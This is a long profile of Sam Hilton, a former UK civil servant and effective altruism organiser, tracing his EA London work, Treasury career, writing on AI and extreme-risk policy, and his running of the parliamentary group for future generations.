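# Sam Hilton: his career and his views on UK policy for extreme risks, including AI

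## Effective altruism and the civil service, to 2018

Sam Hilton is a former UK civil servant who has spent most of his career on two connected projects, building up the effective altruism movement and getting the British government to plan for future disasters. According to his profile at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, he founded and ran Effective Altruism London, spent five years as a government policy adviser, and then coordinated a parliamentary group on future generations and directed research at Charity Entrepreneurship, a programme that helps people start charities. He writes as weeatquince on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He proposed a way for governments to prepare for catastrophe, tried it in Parliament, and published a review of the results in December 2025, so readers can compare his arguments with what happened.

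Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Many but far from all of its members also hold longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermism is different from opposition to political short-termism, the neglect of whatever lies beyond the next election or budget. A minister can want flood defences that last fifty years without having any opinion about humanity's distant future. Hilton makes this distinction. In a 2022 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sam Hilton on Charity Entrepreneurship, Exploratory Altruism, and Longtermist Policy*, he said that the case for better long-term planning in government is probably just as good if one cares only about people alive now.

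Hilton uses "extreme risk" to mean a risk of national or global catastrophe, such as a severe pandemic or an AI disaster, even if it is very unlikely. He later pressed politicians on the subject through an all-party parliamentary group (APPG). An APPG is an informal group of MPs and members of the House of Lords with a shared interest, and it has no power to make law.

### Student groups and a London network

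Hilton got involved in effective altruism in early 2011, when he started helping Giving What We Can with research and outreach in Oxford. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities, and Hilton later used the pledge as a unit for measuring his own results. The movement was tiny, and he expected it to learn quickly. When newcomers asked how anyone could know that global health, animal welfare and AI risk were the best causes, he told them that nobody knew yet and that research would surely find better ones. He told Hear This Idea that most of that research had still not happened a decade later.

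His first traceable publication in the movement is a blog post, "Health vs education", listed under January 2012 in the *Author archive* of 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on choosing a career that does good. Over the next two years he helped run two small charities that spread EA ideas. He was assistant director of one, The Life You Can Save, which encourages giving to charities that fight poverty. The other was The High Impact Network (THINK). 80,000 Hours' *Introducing THINK* (2012) described a plan to launch meetups in universities and cities around the world, with a ready-made curriculum that anyone could teach. According to the EA Forum's short history, *THINK*, the organisation had about 25 volunteers and a presence on about a dozen American campuses before activity declined and another organisation took over the chapters.

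Hilton concluded from that decline that new groups often failed when THINK tried to start them from outside, and did better where a keen student was already there. Duke University was difficult because it had so many societies for doing good that an EA group had little to add.

London suited Hilton better. Effective Altruism London held its first social event in April 2013. By January 2016 it was running about six events a month, up from two a month the year before, on roughly 200 hours a year of Hilton's spare time. He then asked the community to pay him £10 an hour to run it full time. The Centre for Effective Altruism's outreach arm declined to fund the post, though its staff thought it reasonable for others to fund it. One donor offered to match whatever the community raised. The appeal listed reasons not to give. One was that Hilton might be too optimistic, because his first estimate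 of the group's impact had been higher than later ones, and this concern turned out to be justified.

### The Treasury years

Until then EA London had been a sideline. Hilton joined the civil service in 2012, by his own account in his 2022 guide *How to change a system from the inside*, and from 2013 he was a policy adviser at the Treasury. In its Financial Stability team, according to his CSER profile, he "pulled together" the 2016 amendments to the Banking Reform Act. This is presumably the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, which made large banks separate everyday deposits from investment banking after the 2008 crash. The phrase "pulled together" suggests that he coordinated the amendments rather than devising the policy behind them.

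In his other notable post, he led the team responsible for civil nuclear safety policy. The dates of this post are less certain. He left the Treasury in mid-2016 to work for EA London and returned to government, on promotion, towards the end of 2017, so he most likely held the nuclear job after his return. Both jobs dealt with rare but ruinous failures, such as a bank collapse or a reactor accident, and the extreme risks he later worked on are also rare and ruinous.

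His most pointed memory, though, was of austerity. Departments were cutting their budgets while he worked in government, and he told Hear This Idea that the Audit Office had since found that some of the cuts led to higher costs later. He named no particular cut, so this is an illustration and only weak evidence. But the complaint is strong because it rests on the government's own aim of saving money and requires no concern for distant generations.

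In November 2016, two weeks after the US presidential election, Hilton argued on the EA Forum that effective altruists should work on better political systems and policy making. He wrote that most developed countries already have the basics, such as elections, courts and a free press. He wanted additional safeguards, above all those that limit extreme risks, starting in the most powerful countries. His list of fourteen included an unelected chamber able to delay very bad decisions, stronger protection for whistleblowers, a duty on civil servants to write down the evidence for and against a policy, a review of every new policy after a set time, and more decisions for technical bodies modelled on the Bank of England.

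Some of this was small and practical. The Treasury publishes a note on the expected effects of each tax change, but he pointed out that it did not do this for local taxes, and extending the practice looked simple. His larger example was Labour's decision to open its leadership election to a wider vote. The party kept a rule that candidates needed the backing of a minimum number of MPs, but it gave MPs no way to remove a leader whom almost all of them had come to oppose. Hilton thought that someone who knew how parties work, and had time to study the change beforehand, could have spotted the gap and persuaded the right people to close it. He admitted that hindsight might be biasing his judgment.

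He suggested that people who wanted such changes build credibility through good research, perhaps in a think tank, and then wait until a topic reached the political agenda. He rated the scale of the opportunity as huge but the chance of success as fairly low, since a competent person might need years to achieve anything. He rated the results as very hard to measure, since people might never know if a safeguard had prevented a catastrophe. A reform could also backfire; for example, if officials must publish more of their documents, they may write less down.

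The post concluded that this work was clearly more valuable than almost any other policy area. In a footnote, Hilton said that he did not fully agree with this conclusion and had written it to provoke debate. He had originally concluded that the case was still weak and deserved more research. Readers who replied mostly liked the idea but worried about feasibility, and one proposed starting with small countries such as Estonia. Hilton's original conclusion is better supported. The post makes a good case that flaws in political systems matter a great deal, but its only evidence that outsiders could fix them is one example chosen in hindsight.

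### A paid year in London

EA London raised the money, and from June 2016 Hilton was its full-time organiser. Interviewed for *How effective are effective altruists?* in Artefact, a student magazine at the University of the Arts London, he described a movement concerned with which charities work best, which careers do the most good, and which causes matter most. He was willing to believe that most charities achieve little, and he thought some did harm. His example was PlayPumps, roundabouts that were meant to pump village water as children played on them but that adults ended up pushing round by hand. Even so, he said that anyone who called all charity useless had "an incredibly basic view of the world". His own largest donations had gone to a deworming charity and to the Against Malaria Foundation, which he credited with saving a life for every £2,000 to £3,000.

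Hilton thought personal fit mattered most in choosing a career, because the people with the most impact tend to be those who reach the top of their field. He favoured founding new charities and working in policy, which was his own background.

The interviewer was not persuaded, arguing that randomised trials, the movement's preferred evidence, measure what a programme does to its immediate targets and can miss its side effects. The economist Angus Deaton, whom the article quotes, sees development as a political problem that the aid industry often makes worse. He tells young people to go to Washington or London and stop the harm that rich countries do. The interviewer added that advising people to earn a lot in finance and give it away only leads back to charity. The interviewer also argued that a movement that waits for individuals to take up neglected causes will keep neglecting some, because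 people who know poverty and racism at first hand often lack the means to take up those causes.

Deaton's criticism applies more to bednets than to Hilton, who was making a political argument of his own on the Forum. The objection about who sets the agenda is harder to answer. When the interviewer asked about Black Lives Matter, Hilton knew of no EA work on it, and he advised anyone who finds an important issue that nobody is working on to take it on. In October 2017 he conceded part of the objection, writing that EA had little to offer activists, people who wanted systemic change, or anyone who was not a utilitarian (someone who judges actions by the total wellbeing they produce). By then he had set up a working group in which people whose ethics centred on justice and equality decided where to give £1,000.

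That same month he published his accounts of the year. The first compared his results with the forecasts in the original appeal. He assumed that volunteers alone would have achieved a third of the effect on attendance and behaviour and a quarter of the new contacts, and he subtracted those shares to estimate the difference that paying an organiser had made.

| Added by paying an organiser | Forecast, early 2016 | Estimate, October 2017 |
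|---|---|---|
| New contacts | 1,500–2,500 | 2,250 |
| People attending an event | 400–800 | 600 |
| People attending repeatedly | 50–250 | 160 |
| Large changes in behaviour | 30–85 | 12 |
| Giving What We Can pledges (part of the line above) | 20–55 | 8 |

Hilton had predicted attendance well, partly because his estimate counted anyone who came more than once as a "regular" attendee. He had been badly wrong about how much the events would change people's behaviour. He attributed this to relying on surveys in which people rated the change themselves. In one early survey, six of 21 regular attendees reported a significant effect. When he later questioned people who had given the highest rating, some could not point to clear evidence of any change. He noted that his stricter measure ignored plans people had not yet carried out.

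The gap also appears in the Artefact interview, where Hilton said that hundreds of people had attended career workshops that year and that roughly half had changed their career path as a result. His written assessment attributes a little over 20 "impact-adjusted" changes of plan to workshops for more than 250 students. That measure weights each change by its importance rather than counting people, but the figure he gave in the interview still looks like the kind of self-report he had learned to distrust.

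The year cost £19,510 in cash, or about $2,000 for each pledge or equivalent change. Hilton estimated around $1,000 for other EA organisations, an uncertain figure based on conversations with their staff. Including the salary he gave up, the total was nearly £35,000, or about £2,900 for each of the twelve large changes. He had deducted a third of the impact as what volunteers could have achieved without him, a judgement based on the events they had run in earlier years. If they could have achieved half, paying him would have produced nine large changes. He reached no firm view on whether cities should have paid organisers.

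Hilton was more confident about reaching particular professions. EA London listed among its successes the High Impact Policy Engine (HIPE), a network for civil servants who want their careers to do good. It shares the credit with Sophie Dannreuther, later director of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who co-founded HIPE while working in government, according to CSER's profile of her, *Sophie Dannreuther*. Another attendee used contacts from EA London events to help set up the APPG for Future Generations, whose work Hilton later ran. The count of pledges includes neither HIPE nor the APPG, although the APPG mattered more to Hilton's own career than anything the count does include.

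A second post that October tried to explain why some audiences respond and others do not. Hilton wrote the benefit of growing a community as a product:

Impact of growth = A × (P × O) × (I × O)

A is access, or how easily an organiser can reach a group. P is the group's propensity to accept EA ideas, and I is its potential for impact through money, skill or political power. O is the offer, the useful advice the movement has specifically for that group. O appears twice because good advice both attracts people and makes them more effective once they join, so on this model an offer half as good yields a quarter of the benefit.

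Civil servants were his best example. An official in charge of £13 billion of overseas aid had told him that EA was interesting but that he could not see how to apply it to his job. Such interest became easier to direct once Hilton and 80,000 Hours had worked out some career advice for people in government. Hilton also urged caution in the post. He had held off approaching a senior politician who seemed sympathetic, because a public endorsement could have damaged the movement's non-partisan reputation. In September 2018 he added a note to the post saying that he no longer thought the model particularly useful compared with others that could be devised, though he stood by most of the advice.

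### Changing government from within

By then he was back in government. He later gave his fullest account of what he learned from the civil service in *How to change a system from the inside*. Civil servants had written the original for their colleagues, and Hilton adapted it for staff in any large organisation. It covers how an institution functions rather than how to influence its policies. He opens with two flaws he had noticed: the Treasury was pushing out good staff from poor backgrounds, and aid money got close scrutiny when the Department for International Development spent it but not when other departments did. Both had improved within a decade, but he claims no credit because other people had seen the problems and fixed them.

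The guide advises newcomers to wait about six months before trying to change anything, and to find out why the system is as it is, including the good reasons that responsible staff may have for leaving it alone. They should then volunteer with people who already make changes that colleagues accept, do their day job well enough that no manager objects, and get the project into their formal objectives. The guide also recommends fixing small things without asking permission, and asking forgiveness afterwards if necessary. For example, one civil servant saw new colleagues getting lost in an open-plan office, so she devised a numbering system and labelled the desks.

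Larger changes need collaborators and, usually, senior support. The guide's most useful advice is to propose a process instead of a solution. Senior people dislike getting a finished answer from someone junior, but they can agree to a small group with a set of questions, a few meetings and a report at the end without committing themselves to anything. The report is then harder for them to ignore than one person's opinion.

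The evidence for all this is a collection of anonymous stories, nearly all of them successes, and it does not show how often the method fails. One exception is an idea to add questions about ministers' decision making to the annual staff survey and pass the answers to the prime minister. The person who proposed it concluded that it was a bit beyond them. According to the guide, this is because large changes to a system of government need pressure from politicians or from outside, and staff on the inside can only help once that pressure exists.

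## His case for acting on AI policy under uncertainty, 2019 to 2022

From 2019 Hilton wrote less about how to change government and more about what it should do. He began with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. He thought governments could prepare for it even though nobody knew when it would arrive or what form it would take. A common view in effective altruism at the time was that it was too early to recommend policies.

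### Institutions before specific rules

Hilton gave his reasons on the EA Forum in August 2019, in the first of three planned posts. He discussed only what one government could do domestically and took his examples from Britain.

His argument starts from ordinary policy making, where officials often have to plan for futures they cannot foresee and have standard ways of doing it. The Climate Change Act sets targets but leaves open how to meet them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has regular review conferences. Regulators can change their rules as an industry changes, and the Office for National Statistics collects data that later ministers will need. Hilton saw two strategies in these examples. A government can fix whatever should stay constant and leave the rest flexible, or it can give future decision makers the incentives, information and staff to decide well. He could not think of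 anything about transformative AI that a government should fix in 2019, so he chose the second.

He then compared general policies, which improve government decisions of every kind, with specific policies aimed at transformative AI. Specific policies were hard to design without knowing how the technology would develop. They also carried an information hazard, a risk that spreading an idea does harm. If campaigners tell ministers that AI could be immensely powerful, ministers may remember that but forget the danger, which could lead to an arms race. Hilton admitted that specific policies usually have more effect on their target and that most campaign groups pursue them. He later preferred specific requests too. General policies can also do harm, since a state with better access to science might use it to build more dangerous weapons.

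Hilton saw no hurry on most questions about transformative AI, because no government was deciding them. But countries from China to Tunisia were already writing national AI strategies and rules on data and software, and later decisions would build on these. He wanted people worried about transformative AI to help with the decisions governments were already making.

He gave four examples. AI regulators should have expert staff and some independence from ministers, like the Office for Nuclear Regulation or the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which oversees fertility clinics. Senior people at technology firms should meet standards of competence and conduct, as senior bankers must. Governments should adopt laws like Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015. Someone independent should check how the armed forces use AI, as a separate regulator does for defence nuclear safety.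 He was very wary of untested ideas such as giving younger people's votes more weight.

The readers who commented raised no real objection. One found the abbreviation in the title obscure, and another asked how to promote longtermism in policy. Hilton raised four objections himself. Transformative AI might be so unusual that ordinary experience of institutions is no guide to it. Careful decisions are slow, so a country that makes them might lose its lead to a less careful one. An independent check on military AI might hamper an army at a critical moment. Governments might also adopt good practice without prompting, which would make the effort a waste, and he did not answer this last objection.

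Hilton's positive evidence was thin. It consisted of his experience that well-designed institutions make better decisions, and his impression that governance reforms in developing countries can work if reformers adapt them to local conditions. He rated his confidence as medium. His main worry was that he had concluded that the fields he knew best, regulation and institutional design, mattered most. The worry was reasonable, because nearly all his models came from fields he had worked in or near.

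### Lessons from nuclear safety

The same year he tried to be more concrete, partly to test whether policy advocacy suited him. He posted the resulting notes, *Concrete actionable policies relevant to AI safety (written 2019)* (weeatquince, 2022), in December 2022, on a day when the Forum encouraged people to publish unfinished drafts. He left the text unedited and added comments in brackets. He explained that he had simply taken best practice from nuclear safety and applied it to AI, and that the result fell a little short of the standard he would expect of policy research.

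The paper again covers only what a single country could do without a treaty. Its main proposals follow the nuclear regime closely.

| Proposal, 2019 | Nuclear model | His comment, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the risk and make a minister responsible | A named minister answers for the risk of a radiation leak | Governments need not name extreme AI risks, but their rules must still work if such risks appear |
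| Fund research on AI safety and ethics | The state-owned National Nuclear Laboratory | Less keen, because the money might speed up AI itself |
| Record and share cases of AI behaving unexpectedly | International reporting of nuclear incidents | Nice to have |
| Regulate through independent experts | The Office for Nuclear Regulation | Still very keen |
| Build several layers of defence | Independent fail-safes | Too early to do much |
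| Safeguard AI companies against theft | Staff vetting and armed police at nuclear sites | Probably over the top for now, and might worsen a race |

The first proposal depended on the National Risk Register, the public version of the government's classified risk assessment. The 2017 edition covered emergencies with at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years. Hilton wanted the government to look at least 20 years ahead for catastrophic risks and make someone responsible for preparing for each one. He did not ask for transformative AI to go on the register straight away, because experts disagreed so much about the danger that he was not sure a sensible government should recognise it yet. He asked worried academics to build a consensus or show that one existed.

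He calculated that 0.1% of the research councils' £3 billion annual budget would pay for all existing technical work on AI safety worldwide. He based this on the budgets of three small institutes, one of which, CSER, studies many risks besides AI. The figure shows how small the field was, but it is not much use for budgeting.

Hilton gave the most thought to the AI regulator, which he wanted to work like the nuclear inspectorate. Nuclear inspectors set outcomes and let each site decide how to meet them. The industry pays 97% of the cost through fees, and by Hilton's account a quick, constructive conversation settles about nine problems in ten. The inspectors also handle everyday workplace safety, which helps them judge from a site's minor lapses how likely it is to have a serious accident. Hilton's AI regulator would inspect random samples of projects and code. Companies would need advance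 permission only in extreme cases, and directors could be legally liable for failures. The regulator would oversee government and the armed forces as well as industry, and would report to Parliament. In his 2022 comment, he imagined regulators who mostly leave companies alone but can "pull the plug" in an emergency.

He did not discuss a weakness in the nuclear comparison. Inspectors have decades of experience of how reactors fail, but in 2019 nobody had built transformative AI, so nobody had seen it fail. Software can also be copied, while a reactor stays in one place. His approach of judging major dangers from minor lapses works only if the two have similar causes.

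### What Britain did next

Hilton expected the public to demand regulation after a disaster, perhaps a huge cyberattack or a murder by hacked car, and he wanted proposals ready by then. Instead, a popular product, ChatGPT, brought AI to politicians' attention. OpenAI released it about two weeks before he posted his notes.

In March 2021 the government promised to review its risk assessment methods, as Hilton had been urging. The 2023 National Risk Register listed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuing problem rather than a single emergency. But it still covered accidents and natural hazards only five years ahead, and attacks only two years ahead.

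Britain went further on research and in-house expertise. In November 2023 it set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, whose technical staff test advanced models. In July 2025 the institute announced a £15 million programme for outside research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. On safeguarding, the government published a voluntary code of practice for AI cyber security in January 2025, which was much milder than the staff vetting he had suggested.

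Britain did not create the regulator. A white paper in March 2023 left AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicines and competition. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. The institute relies on companies to give it access voluntarily and cannot stop a release. So Britain did most on research, which Hilton had become less enthusiastic about, and least on the regulator, which he still felt strongly about. His notes are very unlikely to have caused any of this, since other people were making similar suggestions by then. Those suggestions also give some support to his unanswered objection that governments might have acted anyway, although the objection applies less well to the regulator.

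### When advocacy can do harm

In December 2019 he wrote about the risks of lobbying in *Managing risk in the EA policy space* (Hilton, 2019). He complained that some researchers were afraid to make any policy suggestion, while people with no experience were planning campaigns that could hurt the public.

He thought the first group overestimated their influence. Perhaps a dozen groups were already pressing the British government for longer-term policy, and perhaps a dozen more on AI. He wrote that an academic without a platform could safely suggest ideas that were "quite possibly terrible", but people with access to power needed to be more careful. They could get a bad policy adopted, put a minister off a good cause, or make an issue partisan so that the other side opposed it. In security policy they could also spread dangerous ideas, and he advised them to talk of an "AI gold rush" rather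 than an arms race.

Hilton thought the risk of a policy request depended less on its size than on who made it, to whom, and whether another country had already tried the idea. Longer gaps between elections would be a big constitutional change, but he thought asking for them could be low-risk if there was good evidence behind the idea. A reader who worked on policy agreed, adding that campaigners often asked for things costing a few thousand pounds, while the reader rarely had time to design a policy costing less than £10 million.

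Hilton also distinguished a policy's ordinary drawbacks from doubts about whether it does any good. A land value tax will burden some pensioners, but that alone is no reason to reject it. A campaign for slower-growing chickens, however, might increase or reduce their suffering overall, and he thought campaigners should settle such questions first. He also thought they should consult others before acting, because if each person judges the danger alone, the one who most underestimates it will go ahead. But he did not think the most cautious member of a group should have a veto.

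His example of a tempting mistake was lobbying governments to spend more aid on bednets. Charity evaluators recommend bednets partly because bednet programmes still need money. Tuberculosis treatment may do more good per pound, but governments and the Gates Foundation already pay for it, so a campaign for bednets could divert money from more effective aid.

### Planning without a forecast

By 2020 Hilton had a broader complaint, which was that longtermists made decisions about the future with the wrong tools. On the Forum that September he criticised their reliance on expected value calculations. These multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

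Expected value = Σ (probability of outcome × value of outcome)

The method works well for comparing health charities with good evidence behind them. Hilton argued that it misleads when the probabilities are little more than guesses, because the answer looks precise and leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of.

Hilton had looked at how other professions plan under uncertainty. From the late 1980s the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, helped the US military develop planning methods that don't need a forecast. In assumption-based planning, for example, planners list the assumptions a plan depends on, ask which could fail, and change the plan so that it would still work if they did. In scenario planning they describe several different futures and look for a plan that works tolerably in all of them. After the 2008 crash, banks also put less weight on estimating how likely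 each disaster was. They assessed how much damage it would do and how exposed they were to it, both without precautions and with the ones they planned.

Hilton reported that people who plan this way could not see why philosophers worry about Pascal's mugging. In that puzzle, a stranger threatens to cause infinite suffering unless you hand over your wallet, and if you decide by expected value, you should hand it over, however unlikely the threat. Hilton thought the puzzle arises only for someone with no other way of deciding. He also complained, on practical grounds, that longtermists were estimating how many stars humanity might settle, when no decision depended on the number, and that they were slow to change plans when the world changed. He wrote that if he had to give money that day to either technical AI safety research or the Against Malaria Foundation, he would choose the foundation.

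Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that he did not recognise the longtermists Hilton described. The funder Open Philanthropy had itself argued against relying on explicit calculations. Shah also defended speculative research on economic growth, because if it had ruled out explosive growth this century, transformative AI would have looked unlikely and money should have moved to other risks. Another reader found prominent arguments that relied heavily on expected value. Hilton conceded that he had relied on a vague impression and had not checked how common such arguments were. This weakens his description of longtermists more than his criticism of the method.

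He tried again, more diplomatically, a year later. Hilton (2021), in *A practical guide to long-term planning*, collected methods from fields such as defence, forestry and climate policy. Nearly all the good long-term plans he found began with a broad vision and became more detailed as the dates got closer. Net zero is his clearest example:

1. Parliament set a target of net zero emissions by 2050.
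2. The Climate Change Committee, an official advisory body, recommends limits on emissions for periods 5 to 15 years ahead.
3. Ministers work out which policies would meet those limits and what they must do first.

Almost no organisation sets targets more than about 30 years ahead, even in forestry. Hilton inferred that the best anyone can usually do is leave the next generation in a good position. The alternative is a plan with built-in points for changing course, such as the Environment Agency's plan for flooding in the Thames Estuary up to 2100.

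He also showed how government discounting reduces the value placed on future benefits. The Treasury discounts them by 3.5% a year, so a benefit of £100 in 30 years counts as about £36 today. Half a percentage point of that reflects a preference for the present, which longtermists reject. Two points reflect the expectation that people will be richer, which is irrelevant if the question is whether anyone survives. The remaining percentage point allows for catastrophe. At a rate of 1% alone, the same £100 would count as about £74.

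Hilton wrote that longtermist researchers did little of this kind of planning. He said they rarely set goals for the next few decades, tested their assumptions or developed scenarios, and that some dismissed the idea of studying existing practice. He offered several explanations, including that academics have different aims and that he might be wrong. He mostly agreed with a reader who replied that longtermism is mainly a way of choosing which problems to work on, and that someone who has chosen nuclear disarmament, for example, may sensibly pursue a short-term goal such as reviving a treaty.

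Another reader asked what a 30-year vision for dealing with misaligned AI would contain. Hilton replied that his planning tools added little where the answer was technical and fairly obvious, such as research into how AI systems work inside. He said they would help with harder political questions, such as how to give future AI developers incentives to serve everyone. He did not sketch the plan, though it would have been the best test of *A practical guide to long-term planning* for readers worried about AI.

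### Unknown risks and known policies

In early 2022 he told Hear This Idea that unknown risks would top his list of the biggest risks this century "by a significant margin". People 50 years ago would probably not have predicted today's main dangers. When he joined the movement about ten years earlier, its members were talking about nanotechnology and AI. That example only partly supports his point, because concern about AI had grown since. But if the worst danger is one nobody has identified, general improvements in how governments spot and handle risks are worth more than a plan for any single threat.

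The interviewer noticed that Hilton had not put much emphasis on AI. Hilton said he did work on it, but that AI policy seemed "less tractable right now". Covid had made politicians interested in pandemics and risk management generally, and it was less clear what anyone could achieve on AI in Britain.

That September he sounded more confident. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Benjamin Hilton, 2022) had set out 80,000 Hours' case that AI might be the world's most pressing problem. In a comment posted as weeatquince, Sam Hilton praised the article but disputed its claim that nobody yet knew which policies would be useful. He thought readers would conclude that people working on AI policy did not know what they were doing and should stop. The article itself recommended testing an advanced AI in a sandbox, a closed environment with no access to the outside world, until its makers were confident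 it was safe. "That is a policy!" he wrote. The US government was drafting voluntary guidance for AI companies, and he was helping to push for the guidance to recommend sandboxing risky systems that could improve themselves.

The two statements are compatible, since a policy can be clearly useful and still hard to get adopted. He was also right that the 80,000 Hours line was too sweeping. But when he posted his 2019 notes three months later, he marked six of their eleven recommendations to government as doubtful or unnecessary. Four of the other five were about improving how government thinks and plans, and the fifth was the regulator. This fits his original argument for starting with institutions and shows why cautious people hesitated to recommend anything more specific.

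Some of them soon changed their minds. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote in 2021 that there was no consensus on how to respond to AI, but by 2023 he had listed policies he tentatively thought would help. Hilton's preference for flexibility has held up less well. His 2019 notes cited a survey in which experts gave a 50% chance of high-level AI by about 2040 to 2050, which would have given good institutions decades to learn. In 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that policies meant to keep options open had felt like all that was possible, but were not enough.

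## Running the parliamentary group for future generations, 2019 to 2025

In March 2019, Hilton took over the day-to-day running of the APPG for Future Generations and began trying out his ideas on politicians while he was still writing them up. His first post on AI policy came five months later.

The idea for the group came from Cambridge. In a paper that first circulated in 2017, Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024) looked at how other countries had tried to represent people not yet born and suggested, among other things, a parliamentary group for Britain. Natalie Jones and a fellow student, Tildy Stokes, spent that summer asking everyone they knew in policy for introductions to MPs. They also asked Hilton, then a civil servant, who doubted that he was much help. They registered the group in October 2017 and, according to CSER, which hosted it, launched it the following January with 18 members.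 One was Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a founder of CSER.

Hilton told this story in a chapter of *The Long View*, edited by Cargill and John (2021). The students had exams coming, so he encouraged them to look for money to pay someone, and together they raised £28,000. He had not expected to take the job himself. In late 2018 the students chose him and Caroline Baylon, who had worked in defence and foresight, as the new secretariat, the outside staff who run a group's events, research and campaigns. He worked four days a week and she worked one.

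They inherited a group with 23 members that held an event about every three months, and few politicians attended. It was also a bad year to start, because Brexit took up nearly all of Parliament's attention. After the December 2019 election, the number of MPs in the group rose from 16 to 35 in two months. Total membership reached 75 in April 2020 and 100 in January 2021. Hilton told a reader of the group's first impact report that the job was like being a personal assistant who also sets the direction. He found speakers, booked rooms and drafted letters, and the politicians did the meetings and television appearances.

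### Three results

The pandemic gave the APPG for Future Generations its first opportunity. Lord Rees, supported by 16 other members, asked the House of Lords for a committee on how Britain assesses and plans for risks of every kind, and the Lords agreed in April 2020. The inquiry was one of only three year-long inquiries set up that year. It could demand witnesses and documents, and the government would have to respond to its recommendations. Hilton was then finishing the group's first impact report, in which he admitted that it had not yet changed any law or policy. He thought the inquiry would not have happened without the group, because everyone else was asking for inquiries into pandemics. The government later responded positively to many of the committee's suggestions.

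The second result came from a paper on risk management by Hilton and Baylon. They interviewed twelve current and former civil servants for it, mostly before Covid, and got a Conservative MP and a Labour MP to write forewords. According to Brian and Hilton (2021), in *APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021*, Cabinet Office staff emailed in November 2020 to say they would review their methods for assessing national risks. The group launched the paper in February 2021, and in March the government publicly promised "to review our approach to risk assessment". They also report that the Deputy National Security Adviser wrote to thank Hilton for contributing.

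That is good evidence that officials read the paper, but weaker evidence that it changed their minds. The officials' private promise came three months before the launch. Before writing the paper, Hilton and his colleague Natasha Brian would have put the chance of a review happening without it at under 10%. Afterwards they put it at about a third, because success had come so easily that they might have been recommending what the government already planned.

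In Scotland the group worked through Philippa Whitford, an MP from the Scottish National Party (SNP), which governs Scotland. She became interested after one of the group's events. The secretariat introduced her to Sophie Howe, then the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, and helped draft a resolution that the SNP conference passed in November 2020. The secretariat then brought Whitford together with charities such as Oxfam Scotland. The SNP's 2021 manifesto promised a law requiring public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and a minister from the Scottish Greens later became responsible for appointing a commissioner.

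### A bill that was never going to pass

The secretariat spent about a quarter of its time on Lord Bird's Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill. Bird, the group's co-chair, founded *The Big Issue*, a magazine sold by homeless people, and wanted government to prevent poverty instead of treating it. The bill was modelled on the Welsh Act that Hilton had recommended in 2019. According to Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2021), it would have made ministers consult the public on national wellbeing goals, made public bodies assess how their plans would affect future generations, and created a commission to speak for those generations. It would also have required a report on risks at least 25 years ahead.

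More than 70 MPs and 40 peers expressed support, and the Conservative MP Simon Fell took up a version in the Commons. According to Parallel Parliament, the government had "reservations about the broad scope" of the bills. A private member's bill almost never becomes law without government support.

The presenters of Hear This Idea put two objections to Hilton in early 2022. The first was that the bill did not mention existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He said this was deliberate. Staff at CSER had advised him to write "global risks", which meant much the same, and to keep their field's label off a bill whose fate nobody could predict. The second objection was that a new public body would make it harder to build things. Hilton replied that in nearly all the cases he had found of government planning well for the long term, someone outside the department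 had a say. He said the bill would not set ministers' goals, so it should help a government that wanted more infrastructure.

Larks and Myers (2022), in *Concerns with the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*, pressed the second objection much harder. They supported the aim but thought the bill might leave future generations worse off. The bill required public bodies to meet present needs "without compromising" the ability of future generations to meet theirs. Read strictly, this could forbid a project with huge benefits because of one small lasting harm. Opponents of building already use vague duties like this to delay projects in court, and judges are badly placed to weigh costs and benefits decades away. They wrote that the Welsh Act had led to the cancellation of a road whose expected benefits were 2.2 times its costs, and then to a halt in all road building.

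Hilton accepted some of this. He would have removed the courts' role, and he thought the draft had too many kinds of oversight. He mainly defended the bill as a campaigning tool. Lord Bird's team had included everybody's favourite idea to win supporters, and a tighter draft could come later. He also wanted a later version to set a date for reviewing whether the law worked.

The critics were right about the text. They objected to its procedures, which would slow down a government whatever its goals, and Hilton's answer on infrastructure only addresses the goals. The campaigning defence is fair in Westminster, but it is weaker once other places start copying the idea, as Scotland was doing, because one of them may pass the draft.

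### *Future Proof* and the research agency

Hilton also worked on a more precise set of proposals in *Future Proof*, a June 2021 report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks. CSER lists eleven authors, including Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, who founded the think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and the philosopher Toby Ord. Hilton wrote the part on risk management, where he adapted for government the "three lines of defence" that banks use. In a bank, the people who take a risk are responsible for managing it, a separate risk department checks on them, and auditors check both. His version included a Chief Risk Officer and an Office for Risk Management. Larks and Myers, who disliked much of the bill, called this a good starting point.

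According to Brian and Hilton, the ideas in *Future Proof* became the basis for much of the think tank's campaigning on resilience. This probably mattered more than anyone realised in 2021, because when Hilton left, a better-staffed organisation was asking for the same things.

Hilton also worked with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Haydn Belfield of CSER on written evidence about a "UK ARPA", the government's planned agency for funding high-risk research. The agency was modelled on the American defence agency behind the early internet, and opened in 2023 as the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Hilton did not count the evidence among the group's results.

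### Lapse and return

After failing to raise enough money to expand, Hilton cut his hours at the start of 2021 and took another job. Brian, a junior colleague hired in 2020, did most of the work until she resigned in March 2022. Baylon then gradually took over and was working full time by the end of that year.

The group's interests changed with its staff. Under Baylon it turned to defence, scenario planning and Ukraine, where MPs set up a similar cross-party group on foresight in May 2022. In *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (weeatquince, 2025), Hilton wrote that effective altruist funders may for a while have paid for work that did not closely match their interests, and that he could have warned them more clearly.

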